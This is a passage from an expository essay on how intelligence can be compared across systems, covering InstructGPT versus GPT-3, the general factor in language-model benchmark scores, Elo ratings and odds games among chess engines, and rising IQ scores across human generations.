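Next-token prediction can also be the wrong goal for comparing two language models. A list of questions on a web page often continues with another question, so a model that only predicts text may respond to a question with another question. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out to give GPT-3 the goal of following a user's instructions instead.

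OpenAI researchers hired 40 contractors to write good responses to a range of prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses. The contractors then ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings, and used its predictions as a reward to train GPT-3 further. They called the result InstructGPT.

The contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. GPT-3 is almost certainly better at predicting web pages, so which model ranks higher depends on whether the goal is to predict web pages or to write responses the contractors prefer.

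When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. GPT-3 could therefore do more of the task than its outputs showed without them.

InstructGPT did not dominate GPT-3, however, because the new training made it worse on some public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some text prediction back into the training greatly reduced these losses.

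The result also depends on who the judges were. Ouyang and colleagues say they matched the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, but both groups were doing the same job for the same employer.

### The case against a single scale

Philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we should expect such reversals. They argue against the "linear model", the view that we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. People who speak of progress from narrow AI to human-level AI to superintelligence usually assume this model. So do people who predict that intelligence will grow exponentially, since that growth has to be measured as a single quantity.

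Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do. In their view, no one has a non-arbitrary way to weigh different types of goal against each other, or even to count them. For example, board games make up three quarters of the total if we count language, chess, Go and checkers as four equally weighted types of task, but only half if we count language and board games as two. An evaluator could build a formula that gives some system an intelligence of 3.56, but another formula, about as plausible, would give a very different number.

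They don't think human abilities are a natural standard either. People can't detect electric fields in water or dodge softballs while hovering in the air. It also isn't clear which human abilities belong in the same measure. Making sense of a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to group it with solving word puzzles.

They call a humanlike pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence". An AI with strange intelligence can be far better than people at some things and still make mistakes that few people would make.

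Researchers can alter a photograph in ways no person would notice and cause an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) to get it badly wrong. Critics of AI often treat such mistakes as proof that a system isn't really intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a mistake no human would make would place the program far below us if all abilities could be ranked on a single scale, but if there are many dimensions, it shows only that the program has a blind spot. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody thinks these disprove human intelligence. The mistakes may also make some sense, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which classifiers responded consistently to image features that people can't see.

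Similarly, a language model's impressive successes, such as a high score on an IQ test, don't show that it has other human abilities.

I think they are right about isolated failures, although the argument would hold even if ability were measured on a single scale, since a strong chess player sometimes blunders. How much failures matter depends on how often a system fails and at what. Misreading one picture in 10,000 is harmless in a program that sorts holiday photographs but may be unacceptable in one that steers a car.

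How much a single number leaves out is partly an empirical question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that it loses a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". They believe the correlations are weak, citing research on animals and the psychologist Howard Gardner's work on people, but the evidence from test scores mostly contradicts this.

### The general factor

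In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers measure this with a correlation, which is 1 if scores on two tests match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. Spearman proposed that a *general factor*, a single underlying quantity, explains why the scores go together. In human samples, this factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

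Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. A later study, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), put the figure at 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that a single component accounted for 79% across 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (one model can appear under several settings).

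Some of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. Many AI tests have hundreds of questions, so luck affects the scores less. On the six shortest tests, Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.63. None of their tests covered spatial ability. Three of the 12 scores measured general knowledge and were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99. But even among the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test, the average correlation is only 0.55 to 0.60.

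Benchmark scores also correlate partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Epoch AI notes that including models released years apart raises the correlations, and in Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the upward trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, and the main component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. So even among models of the same age, those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

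Krakauer thinks the general factor is getting weaker as models specialize. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models that reason at length appeared. But the second group contained only four models, too few to show a trend.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the general factor in AI, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

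Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, weaker pattern in the scores. Some models were good at multi-step computer tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. Most of them were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic had concentrated on such tasks. If the contingent explanation is right, the general factor partly reflects which goals developers chose, and it could weaken if they chose differently.

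### How much does a correlation settle?

If scores on two tests are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.73, the tests will rank about 24% of pairs of models in opposite orders. The share rises to a third at a correlation of 0.5, roughly the figure for people, and to half if the tests are unrelated. A single score is therefore a useful summary but a poor guide to which of two similar models is better at a particular job.

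Zhu tested whether one number is enough to describe a model's ability by predicting each model's score on a benchmark from its scores on the others. For four benchmarks based on paid or practical work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation. A description with three factors raised this to 81%, but this small gain disappeared with some other prediction methods.

The bigger problem is that a general factor describes a population. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, stress that it does not say how general any one individual is. Nor does a factor found among models tell us how to compare a model with a person. Suppose that three models and three people take a knowledge test and a puzzle test. (The scores are invented.)

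| | Knowledge | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 15 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 25 |
| Person 1 | 20 | 70 |
| Person 2 | 30 | 80 |
| Person 3 | 40 | 90 |

The two tests correlate perfectly among the models and among the people, so each group has the strongest possible general factor and its members are easy to rank. But Model 3 scores higher than Person 1 on knowledge and lower on puzzles. Model 3 comes out ahead overall if knowledge gets more than 3/7 of the weight (about 43%), and Person 1 does if it gets less. The correlations within each group don't help us choose that weight.

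Real AI systems seem to resemble the models in this table. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, the six systems had similar patterns of ability and differed mainly in overall level. All tended to be strong in language and stored knowledge and weak in planning. This makes them easier to rank against each other, but people may not share the pattern.

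The general factor is a partial answer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument. Among language models built in similar ways, one number captures much more than they suggest. Their argument holds up better for the comparison they care about most, between AI and people.

### Superiority without a formula

Another reply is that arbitrary weights don't matter when one system dominates another, because it ranks higher under all of them.

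Strong correlations between tests make dominance more common. If 12 tests have bell-shaped scores and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.73, then in about a third of randomly chosen pairs of models, one model beats the other on all 12 tests. If the tests were unrelated, this would happen in only about one pair in 2,000. The general factor is therefore useful to someone who rejects the idea that intelligence is one-dimensional, because it makes more comparisons possible without assigning weights to the tests.

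A looser version of this reply drops the requirement to win everywhere. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of AI, says plainly that it is. People have built machines that fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a whale, while a falcon would drown in the sea and a whale can't fly. Deep Blue could beat almost anyone at chess but could not play checkers or drive to the shop for milk. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, was more general, because variants of its algorithm also learned chess and Atari video games.

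*If Anyone Builds It* admits that nobody has a mature theory of generality or a way to quantify challenges and environments. But we can still tell that people are more general than mice, just as we can see that a mountain is taller than a house without measuring either.

Building aircraft and submarines took many people and centuries of accumulated knowledge, so they are not ideal evidence about individual minds. Deep Blue is a better example, and the two sides agree about it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that chess machines are narrow compared with us "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Deep Blue beats a typical person at chess but loses at thousands of other things, so only a very strange weighting of goals would rank it higher overall. People do not strictly dominate Deep Blue, but they come close enough for most purposes.

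However, Chilson and Schwitzgebel go too far when they conclude that AI is much more likely to have a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities than to beat people at virtually everything. The fact that intelligence has many dimensions and no correct weighting doesn't make the second outcome less likely, because its likelihood depends on how AI develops. A system that beat people at virtually everything would rank above us under almost any weighting.

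### When two tests disagree

*On the Measure of a Model* compares language models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their scores on LMArena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The trends differ, and users don't necessarily prefer the model that does better on the puzzles. The paper concludes that intelligence tests are poor predictors of what people want from a model.

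This finding is limited evidence against the general factor. Even strongly correlated tests rank many pairs of models in different orders. The puzzles were also so hard for early language models that the models' scores barely differed, and a test that nearly every model fails can't closely match the rankings from any other test. Two benchmarks can also disagree when many benchmarks agree strongly overall. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories.

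The finding matters more for dominance, because if one model leads on ARC-AGI and another leads on LMArena, neither dominates the other, even if scores on other benchmarks are strongly correlated.

We don't need a formula to see that a person is more general than Deep Blue. But when two chatbots lead on different tests, neither is obviously superior, and their ranking depends on how much weight we give each test.

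In 2022, one could say with some confidence that people were better than language models at nearly everything except predicting text. Today, neither people nor the best models are close to being better than the other at nearly everything. GPT-6.2 scored 100% on the ARC-AGI games but fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Comparisons that survive

Comparing systems on one stated goal doesn't require deciding how much different goals matter. GPT-3 predicted web text better than the people who tried the same task, and contractors judged that InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3. Both claims are clear and testable. They become misleading only when someone leaves out the goal and says that one system is simply more intelligent.

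Evaluators can also still use dominance, where one system is better than another at every goal, provided that they list the goals. A single odd failure breaks strict dominance, even though it is weak evidence about a system's general ability. In practice, it is usually more useful to claim that one system is better at almost everything on a long list, and name the exceptions, than to claim that it is better at everything.

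An evaluator can also compare systems over a stated range of goals. This requires giving each goal a weight, which can be based on the purpose of the comparison. Ouyang and colleagues drew their prompts mostly from requests that customers had sent to OpenAI. In one of their datasets, about 46% of the requests asked the model to generate text, 12% asked open questions, and 2% asked it to extract information from a document. An average over such a sample weights each task by how often customers requested it. This average doesn't measure intelligence in general, but it is a good way to choose a model for those customers.

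Comparing models on customers' prompts gave different results from the usual tests. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on two large collections of public language tasks, then compared these models and InstructGPT with the same baseline. On the customers' prompts, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the baseline 73% of the time, but preferred the other two models only 27% and 30% of the time.

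*On the Measure of a Model* recommends a similar approach in place of tests of intelligence. It defines a model's *generality* as its expected performance across a range of tasks, each with some probability of occurring. The paper presents this as a more stable foundation because it assumes neither a fixed set of tasks nor a hidden quantity called intelligence, but the probabilities still act as weights on the tasks.

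Hernández-Orallo and colleagues sort tasks by difficulty to try to reduce the dependence on how they are grouped. They plot a system's success rate against difficulty and call the area under the curve its *capability*. A system is *general* if it succeeds consistently up to some level of difficulty and then fails, rather than solving some hard problems and missing easy ones. On 25 problems that involved continuing a series of letters, one person was more general than a computer program but less capable. The two measures separate breadth from strength without comparing the system with a population, but the evaluator still has to choose the problems and decide what makes one harder than another.

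## Chess engines since 1997: one goal compared across time

Comparing chess programs avoids many of the problems of comparing chatbots, because every player has the same goal and it hasn't changed since Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Old programs still run, so engines (programs that play chess) from different decades can play each other. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers*, which offers prizes for experiments on this question, says chess has an "unusually long history and unusually clear (and consistent) performance metrics". But some famous players can no longer be tested, and the best engines now compete at different versions of the game.

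### The Elo formula

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

Suppose A is rated 1,800 and B 1,600. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10<sup>−0.5</sup> is 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. If they never draw, A has a 76% chance of winning each game. A could also average 0.76 with 52 wins and 48 draws in 100 games. The formula uses only the difference in ratings, so it gives the same result for players rated 2,800 and 2,600.

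After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a constant of 20, B gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points, for beating A. A would gain only about 5 for beating B.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the human range as ratings from about 800, for a beginner, to 2,882, the highest on record. Machines took about 49 years to cross it. The essay *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, by an amateur rated about 1,100, uses the rating formula to estimate the author's chances of winning at 1 in 24,000 against the former world champion Magnus Carlsen and 1 in 1.3 million against Stockfish 14, a version of the leading engine. Nobody has played enough games to check these estimates, and the essay warns that the formula is crude for very large rating gaps.

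### Linking players who never met

Elo ratings can compare players who never met if a chain of games connects them. Suppose A scores two points for every one of B's, and B scores three for every one of C's. The formula then predicts that A will score six for every one of C's. The Elo gaps of 120 and 191 points add up to 311.

The developers of Stockfish reported that version 18 was up to 46 Elo points stronger than version 17, and later that version 19 was up to 44 points stronger than version 18. From these figures, version 19 would be expected to score up to 63% against version 17. Anyone can test this prediction by playing the two versions against each other.

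However, the estimated gap between two engines can depend on which opponents are used to compare them. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares two estimates of the gap between Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. When the developers tested versions of Stockfish against each other, the gap was 631 points. On a rating list that included many other engines, it was 379. Improvements that work well against a near-copy of the same program seem to help less against other opponents.

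A chain also needs a fixed starting point, because the formula gives only rating differences. In 2026 a version of the engine Leela Chess Zero played blitz (games of a few minutes) against strong players. It started without its queen, and they started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives the engine's performance as 2,582 on the blitz scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, 2,860 on the website Lichess and 3,036 on Chess.com. All three figures describe the same games, but each organization's ratings come from a different pool of players.

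The ratings of top engines are barely comparable with human ratings any more. The Stockfish project says it is almost impossible to rate its engine on the human scale, because a person would have to play it until they had at least a handful of wins and draws.

Chess programs are better than human players as a reference for comparing playing strength across years. Stockfish 8 plays as well today as it did in 2016 if it has the same computer and the same time, whereas a person improves and then declines. Human ratings also measure strength relative to contemporaries, so a rating of 2,800 in 1997 may represent a different level of play from the same rating in 2026.

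### Better programs or faster computers?

Chess engines have improved partly because computers have. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes one jump in the rating record partly to new hardware and partly to software. An experimenter can change a chess program's hardware while holding its software fixed, or the reverse.

*Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, describes how a modern chess program would have played on old computers. The experiment used Stockfish 8, rated about 3,400 on a 2019 computer, and limited how many positions it could search. The slowed versions played thousands of games against each other and against older engines. The post then works out which computers would have run Stockfish at each speed.

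Stockfish 8 still played at about 2,850 Elo, Kasparov's level, when running at 68 million instructions per second. A 486 PC from 1994 could run about 70 million. With software from 2016, a desktop computer could therefore have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. The post estimates that better software had the same effect as 100 to 1,000 times more computing power.

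The 2,850 figure comes from a chain of ratings, since the slowed program never played a grandmaster. The experiment also kept memory constant, which may have overstated what a 1994 PC could do. But even an error of 100 points would not change the conclusion much.

The computer can also affect which program is better. Leela relies on a large neural network, which runs poorly on old processors. Such engines can beat conventional ones on modern hardware, but to reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 1990s PC, Leela needed roughly twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8.

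The results of running an old engine on a new computer are harder to interpret. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Stockfish won all 1,000 games against Rebel 6.0, a strong program from the 1990s. A shutout sets a lower limit on the gap in strength, but the gap could be much larger. A player rated 1,200 points below its opponent should score about one point in 1,000 games, and one rated 2,000 points below about one in 100,000, so either could easily lose all 1,000.

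The post got a more informative result by giving the older program extra time. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. Good home computers became about eight times faster between 2013 and 2021, which was worth 189 points to Stockfish 3. The post divides 189 by gaps of 631 and 379 points to conclude that hardware explains 30 to 50% of the progress in those years. That is probably too high, because those gaps are between versions running on equal hardware and so measure software alone. Adding the 189 points to each gap gives the total progress, and hardware's share of that is 23 to 33%.

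Progress can also be measured by how much more time an older engine needs to play as well as a newer one. This measure is useful because it doesn't depend on Elo ratings, but it varies with the length of the games. According to *Useful data*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, version 14 needs about 6 times as long as version 17 to play equally well in very fast games. When the time limit for both is six times as long, the factor rises to about 16.

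### Deep Blue, AlphaZero and the old champions

IBM retired Deep Blue after the 1997 match, so nobody can test it against modern engines. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½, a score that corresponds to a lead of 58 rating points. But six games are far too few for a reliable rating. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from 140 points below Kasparov to 300 above him.

Search speed gives only an indirect comparison of chess engines. Coding Horror's *Chess* says Deep Blue searched 200 million positions per second in 1997. The fastest computers run Stockfish 18 at over 500 million, only about two and a half times as many. Most of Stockfish's advantage must therefore come from making better choices about which positions to search and judging them more accurately.

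AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is also hard to compare with later engines because DeepMind never released it. It beat Stockfish in a match, and Stockfish's developers later announced that version 11 was 150 rating points stronger than the version that lost. If AlphaZero's lead was well under 150 points, version 11 was probably stronger than AlphaZero. The margin is needed because gaps between versions of Stockfish tend to shrink when they play other engines.

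Dead champions can't play new games, but a strong engine can evaluate every move in their recorded ones. If the engine values a position at +0.5 after the move it rates best and +0.2 after the move the champion played, the champion lost 0.3 on that move. Averaging these losses over many games gives an average error for each player, even if the players lived a century apart. In 2006 the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko did this for games from world championship matches. José Raúl Capablanca, champion from 1921 to 1927, had the smallest average error.

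Part of Capablanca's lead may come from his preference for simple positions, where mistakes are easier to avoid. Guid and Bratko tried to correct for this. Comparisons with today's players have the opposite bias, because those players have studied with engines and so find it easier to choose the moves an engine prefers.

The method also treats playing the moves the engine rates highest as the goal. Stockfish's evaluations are based on games against itself, and a score of +1 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. A champion therefore loses points for setting a trap that Stockfish would avoid, even if every human opponent of the time would have fallen into it.

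### Starting from unequal positions

Top engines of similar strength draw nearly all their games from the normal starting position or any balanced opening, which makes it hard to tell which is stronger. The Stockfish project gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better, but its score of 58.5% corresponds to a lead of only 60 Elo points. If the draws didn't count, the lead would be 391.

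Organizers therefore start games from positions that favour one side, and each engine plays both sides. Draws in the 100-game final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) fell from 81 in the 2018–19 season to 36 in 2026. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won the 2026 final by 59 to 41. The fall in draws is probably due mostly to more lopsided openings, since the engines had not become more careless.

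These openings test how well an engine exploits an advantage and survives a disadvantage, and the results can differ from those in balanced games. In the final that ended in February 2021, the organizers arranged the openings from least to most biased. *My TCEC Experience* (2021), a blog, records that 28 of the first 30 games were draws and that Stockfish and Leela had five wins each after 70. In the last 30 games, Stockfish won nine and Leela three. Equally good engines would produce a split at least that favourable to Stockfish about 7% of the time. But grandmaster Matthew Sadler notes in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* that Stockfish had also pulled away late in the previous season, when it defended unbalanced openings much better.

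The openings also affect the size of a lead. In the slower of the *Useful data* tests, Stockfish 17 led version 14 by 164 points from unbalanced openings and 72 from balanced ones. *Useful data* recommends instead comparing how many pairs of games each engine wins, ignoring tied pairs. On that measure the leads were much closer, at 221 and 205.

The order of engines is more robust. The developers ran a tournament of versions 7 to 15 with three sets of openings, and every version finished above its predecessor with each set. The gap between versions 7 and 15 was 628, 661 or 555 points, depending on the openings.

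### Playing without a queen

A strong player can make a game against a weaker one more even by giving *odds*, which means starting without one or more pieces. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes games that its author, an amateur player, played against Stockfish 14. At queen odds, the amateur won nine games out of ten. At rook odds, the amateur lost about 20 games before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win one.

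Stockfish searches for the best move against an opponent who replies perfectly. That works well in an even game but badly in a lost one. Suppose an engine playing without a queen has two possible moves. A quiet move gives it a 5% chance of winning. A trap gives it a 60% chance if the opponent overlooks the right reply, and none if the opponent finds it. An engine that assumes perfect replies chooses the quiet move. But if real opponents miss the right reply 30% of the time, the trap wins 18% of games, compared with 5% for the quiet move.

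Leela's developers built engines that take human error into account. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they trained Leela's network on games in which it gave knight odds to an engine that imitated strong human play. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduced a second improvement, which changed how the engine searches. The engine first searches the opponent's replies in the usual way. After a set number of visits to a position, it stops refining its estimate of which replies the opponent will choose, but keeps looking for its own best moves against that imperfect opponent.

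Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more computation helped the engine only up to a point. Beyond that, it began to play like an engine built for normal chess and won less often, because the extra computation was making it better at the wrong goal.

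Leela, one of the specialized engines, has beaten grandmasters even when it started with fewer pieces. In 2024 it played 18 games against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman without one of its knights, winning 14 and losing 2. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world rankings, lost to it 14–2 in blitz, also with an extra knight. In a 2026 challenge, Leela played without its queen and its opponents without a knight. Jeffery Xiong was the only one of several grandmasters to beat it over a series of blitz games, winning 20 to 14.

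By late 2025, a person needed nearly the strength of an international master (a rating of about 2,400) to break even with Leela in blitz at full queen odds, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The amateur who easily beat Stockfish was rated 1,100. People play much worse in blitz, but that difference in conditions is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 1,000 points.

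The order is reversed in normal chess, where Stockfish beat Leela in the 2025 TCEC final with 36 wins to 21. Neither program dominates the other even within chess, because winning from an even position against the best engine is a different goal from beating a person after starting without a queen. Sadler writes on his website that in odds chess the best moves matter much less than keeping up the tension, and that the engine often has to accept an even worse position to create winning chances. An engine that evaluated those moves by the standard used for past champions would mark many as mistakes.

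### What a rating gap measures

Under the Elo formula, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. Where the formula holds, Elo is therefore an interval scale for the logarithm of the odds. But the step from 1,600 to 2,000 may not take the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 2,000 to 2,400.

The odds depend on the contest as well as on the players. Suppose one player wins 64% of games against another and they never draw, which is a gap of 100 Elo points. If they play best-of-three matches instead, the better player wins 70% of them, a gap of 151 points. The gap grows even though the players' skill hasn't changed, because luck matters less in a longer contest.

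Performance also depends on how much time the human players have. In Jerusalem in November 2025, Leela gave rook odds in 31 games against people who each had 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, for a score of 71%. Its opponents' average rating was 2,166, so the formula gives a performance of 2,321. In three-minute blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, with the same handicap, its performance was 2,909. The difference of almost 600 points is mostly because people play worse when they are short of time.

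Equal increases in resources also do not give equal gains in rating. In the *Useful data* tournament, 20% more thinking time added 38 points to Stockfish 7's rating but only about 25 to Stockfish 15's. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimates of how much an extra knight adds to a player's effective rating: around 1,000 points near international master level, perhaps 600 for a player rated 1,800, and about 50 for an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon blunder a piece anyway.

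A rating gap therefore predicts how often one player will beat another under conditions like those in which they earned their ratings. It does not measure an amount of chess ability, let alone intelligence. The same limit applies when researchers use a similar formula to combine scores on AI tests.

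## Rising IQ scores: comparing human generations

The goal of chess stayed the same while engines improved. Psychologists have compared human generations in a similar way, by giving them much the same intelligence tests for over a century. Average scores rose so much that, taken literally, they would mean about half the people of 1900 were intellectually disabled, which hardly anyone believes. A test can rank people well within each generation and still mislead when used to compare generations.

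### A century of rising scores

Researchers call the rise in IQ scores the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it in many countries in the 1980s. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from 271 samples in 31 countries, covering almost 4 million people. Between 1909 and 2013, scores rose by an average of 2.8 points a decade, or about 29 points in total. Scores rose faster on some kinds of test than on others.

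| Kind of test | What it asks for | Gain per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Reasoning that needs little knowledge, such as continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4.1 points |
| Spatial | Picturing how an object looks when rotated | 3.0 points |
| Full-scale | A mixture of tasks | 2.8 points |
| Crystallized | Knowledge, such as vocabulary or capital cities | 2.1 points |

The pace also changed over time. Fluid scores rose by 9.3 points a decade from 1924 to 1935, but by only 2.2 after 1985. Crystallized scores almost stopped rising after 1987.

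In some countries scores have since fallen. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of young Danish men, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries and an analysis that found them in 13 countries on four continents. The decline isn't universal. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* found that Austrian pilots and air traffic controllers improved on all 12 parts of a test between 1992 and 2007, though the sample was small and highly selected. Scores on one part, verbal analogies, had fallen by 2016.

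### Why the average is always 100

An IQ score compares a person with a sample of other people. Test makers give a new test to a large group meant to represent the population. They set the group's average at 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, at 15. When they revise the test, they repeat the process with a new group, so the average returns to 100 even if people now get more questions right.

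Suppose that people in a 1950 sample answer 30 questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and that people in a 1975 sample average 33 on the same questions, with the same spread. (The numbers are invented.)

| | 1950 sample | 1975 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers | 30 | 33 |
| Average IQ by the 1950 standard | 100 | 107.5 |
| Average IQ by the 1975 standard | 92.5 | 100 |

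The official average is 100 on both versions, so comparing the averages wouldn't reveal a rise. Real revisions usually change some of the questions too, so the numbers of correct answers aren't comparable either. To measure the rise, researchers have to give both versions to the same people. *Rising Scores on IQ tests* describes Flynn's 1984 summary of many such studies. In almost every one, people scored higher on the older version.

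The choice of test version can matter a great deal to the person taking it. Pietschnig and Voracek note that IQ results can affect who receives special education and, in some countries, who can face the death penalty. New versions of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children came out in 1974 and 1991. If scores rise by three points a decade, a child who scored 72 on the 1974 version in 1991 would have scored about 67 on the new one, which is below the usual cut-off of around 70 for intellectual disability.

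*To g or Not to g?* found the same effect among 1,187 American children who took three versions of the WISC between 1957 and 1999. Average scores rose from one generation to the next and fell from one version to the next. Comparing versions suggested larger gains on the non-verbal parts, but comparing generations suggested slightly larger gains on the verbal parts. The difference between verbal and non-verbal gains therefore depends partly on how researchers measure the change.

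### Were people in 1900 severely impaired?

Smithsonian magazine's *Are You Smarter Than Your Grandfather?* quotes the writer Malcolm Gladwell, who projected the rise in IQ scores backwards. If a typical American teenager today has an IQ of 100, their grandparents averaged 82, and the schoolchildren of 1900 averaged about 70. About half of those children would then have scored below 70, compared with about 2% of people today.

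Less extreme projections are also hard to believe. According to Wikipedia's *Flynn effect*, the psychologist Ulric Neisser estimated that the average American of 1932 would have scored 80 by later standards. If scores followed a bell curve with the usual spread, a quarter of the population would have fallen below 70, and only about one person in 2,300 would have reached 130. In a 2013 talk quoted by st.network, Flynn said that people today would average 130 by the standards of a century ago, which would put the average person in roughly the top 2% of the population then.

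The people of 1900 ran farms, railways and governments, and most of them managed everyday life without special help. Either the tests miss much of what it takes to do these things, or a given score didn't mean the same in 1900 as it does today. Flynn's explanation involves some of both.

### What school and work taught

In *How We Know That Humans Are Getting Smarter*, Flynn (2012) imagines an archaeologist who finds the records of a test that counted how many bullets a soldier could put into a target in a minute. The best score was 5 in 1865, 10 in 1898 and 50 in 1918. The test never changed, but soldiers had gone from primitive rifles to repeating rifles and then to machine guns. The test could identify the best shot in any one year, but the rise from 5 to 50 doesn't show whether soldiers' aim improved.

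In Flynn's view, the way people think also changed. An American child in 1900, asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. A modern child says that both are animals. Only the modern answer gets credit on the test, though the older one is also true and arguably more useful to a hunter.

People also became more willing to reason about imaginary situations. Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?* describes the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with peasants. He told them that bears are always white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow at the North Pole, then asked what colour the bears there are. They replied that they had only ever seen brown bears.

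Flynn traces these changes ultimately to the Industrial Revolution. Schools in 1910 made children memorize facts about the world, whereas modern schools teach them how things are related. The share of Americans with some education after high school rose from about 12% in 1950 to 52%, and far more people now do technical, managerial or professional work. Later generations therefore had much more practice at achieving the goals that the tests reward.

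Results on different parts of the tests fit this account fairly well. Over about 50 years, Americans gained around 25 points on the Similarities section of the Wechsler tests, which contains questions like the one about dogs and rabbits. They gained very little on arithmetic. Between 1953 and 2006, adults' vocabulary scores rose by 17.4 points, while children's rose by only about 4 in a similar period. Flynn attributes the adults' gains partly to university and to jobs that demand a large vocabulary.

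But schooling can't be the whole explanation. Pietschnig and Voracek cite studies in which scores rose among children too young for school, and others in which large gains remained after researchers accounted for education. They think the main cause is related to how early people mature and reproduce, which tends to change as conditions become safer and healthier. They attribute the differences between kinds of test partly to growing prosperity. Better health could have raised scores generally, while schools raised them most on questions about classification.

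Flynn thinks that people have learned to solve a wider range of problems, and he doesn't dismiss the gains as an artifact of the tests. He points out that the comparison with guns fails in one respect, because a new habit of thought changes the person and perhaps the brain, while a new gun leaves the soldier much as he was. Still, he would rather call people today "more modern" than more intelligent. He does not think that they have better brains at conception, or that their ancestors were too stupid for everyday life.

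### When equal ability gives unequal scores

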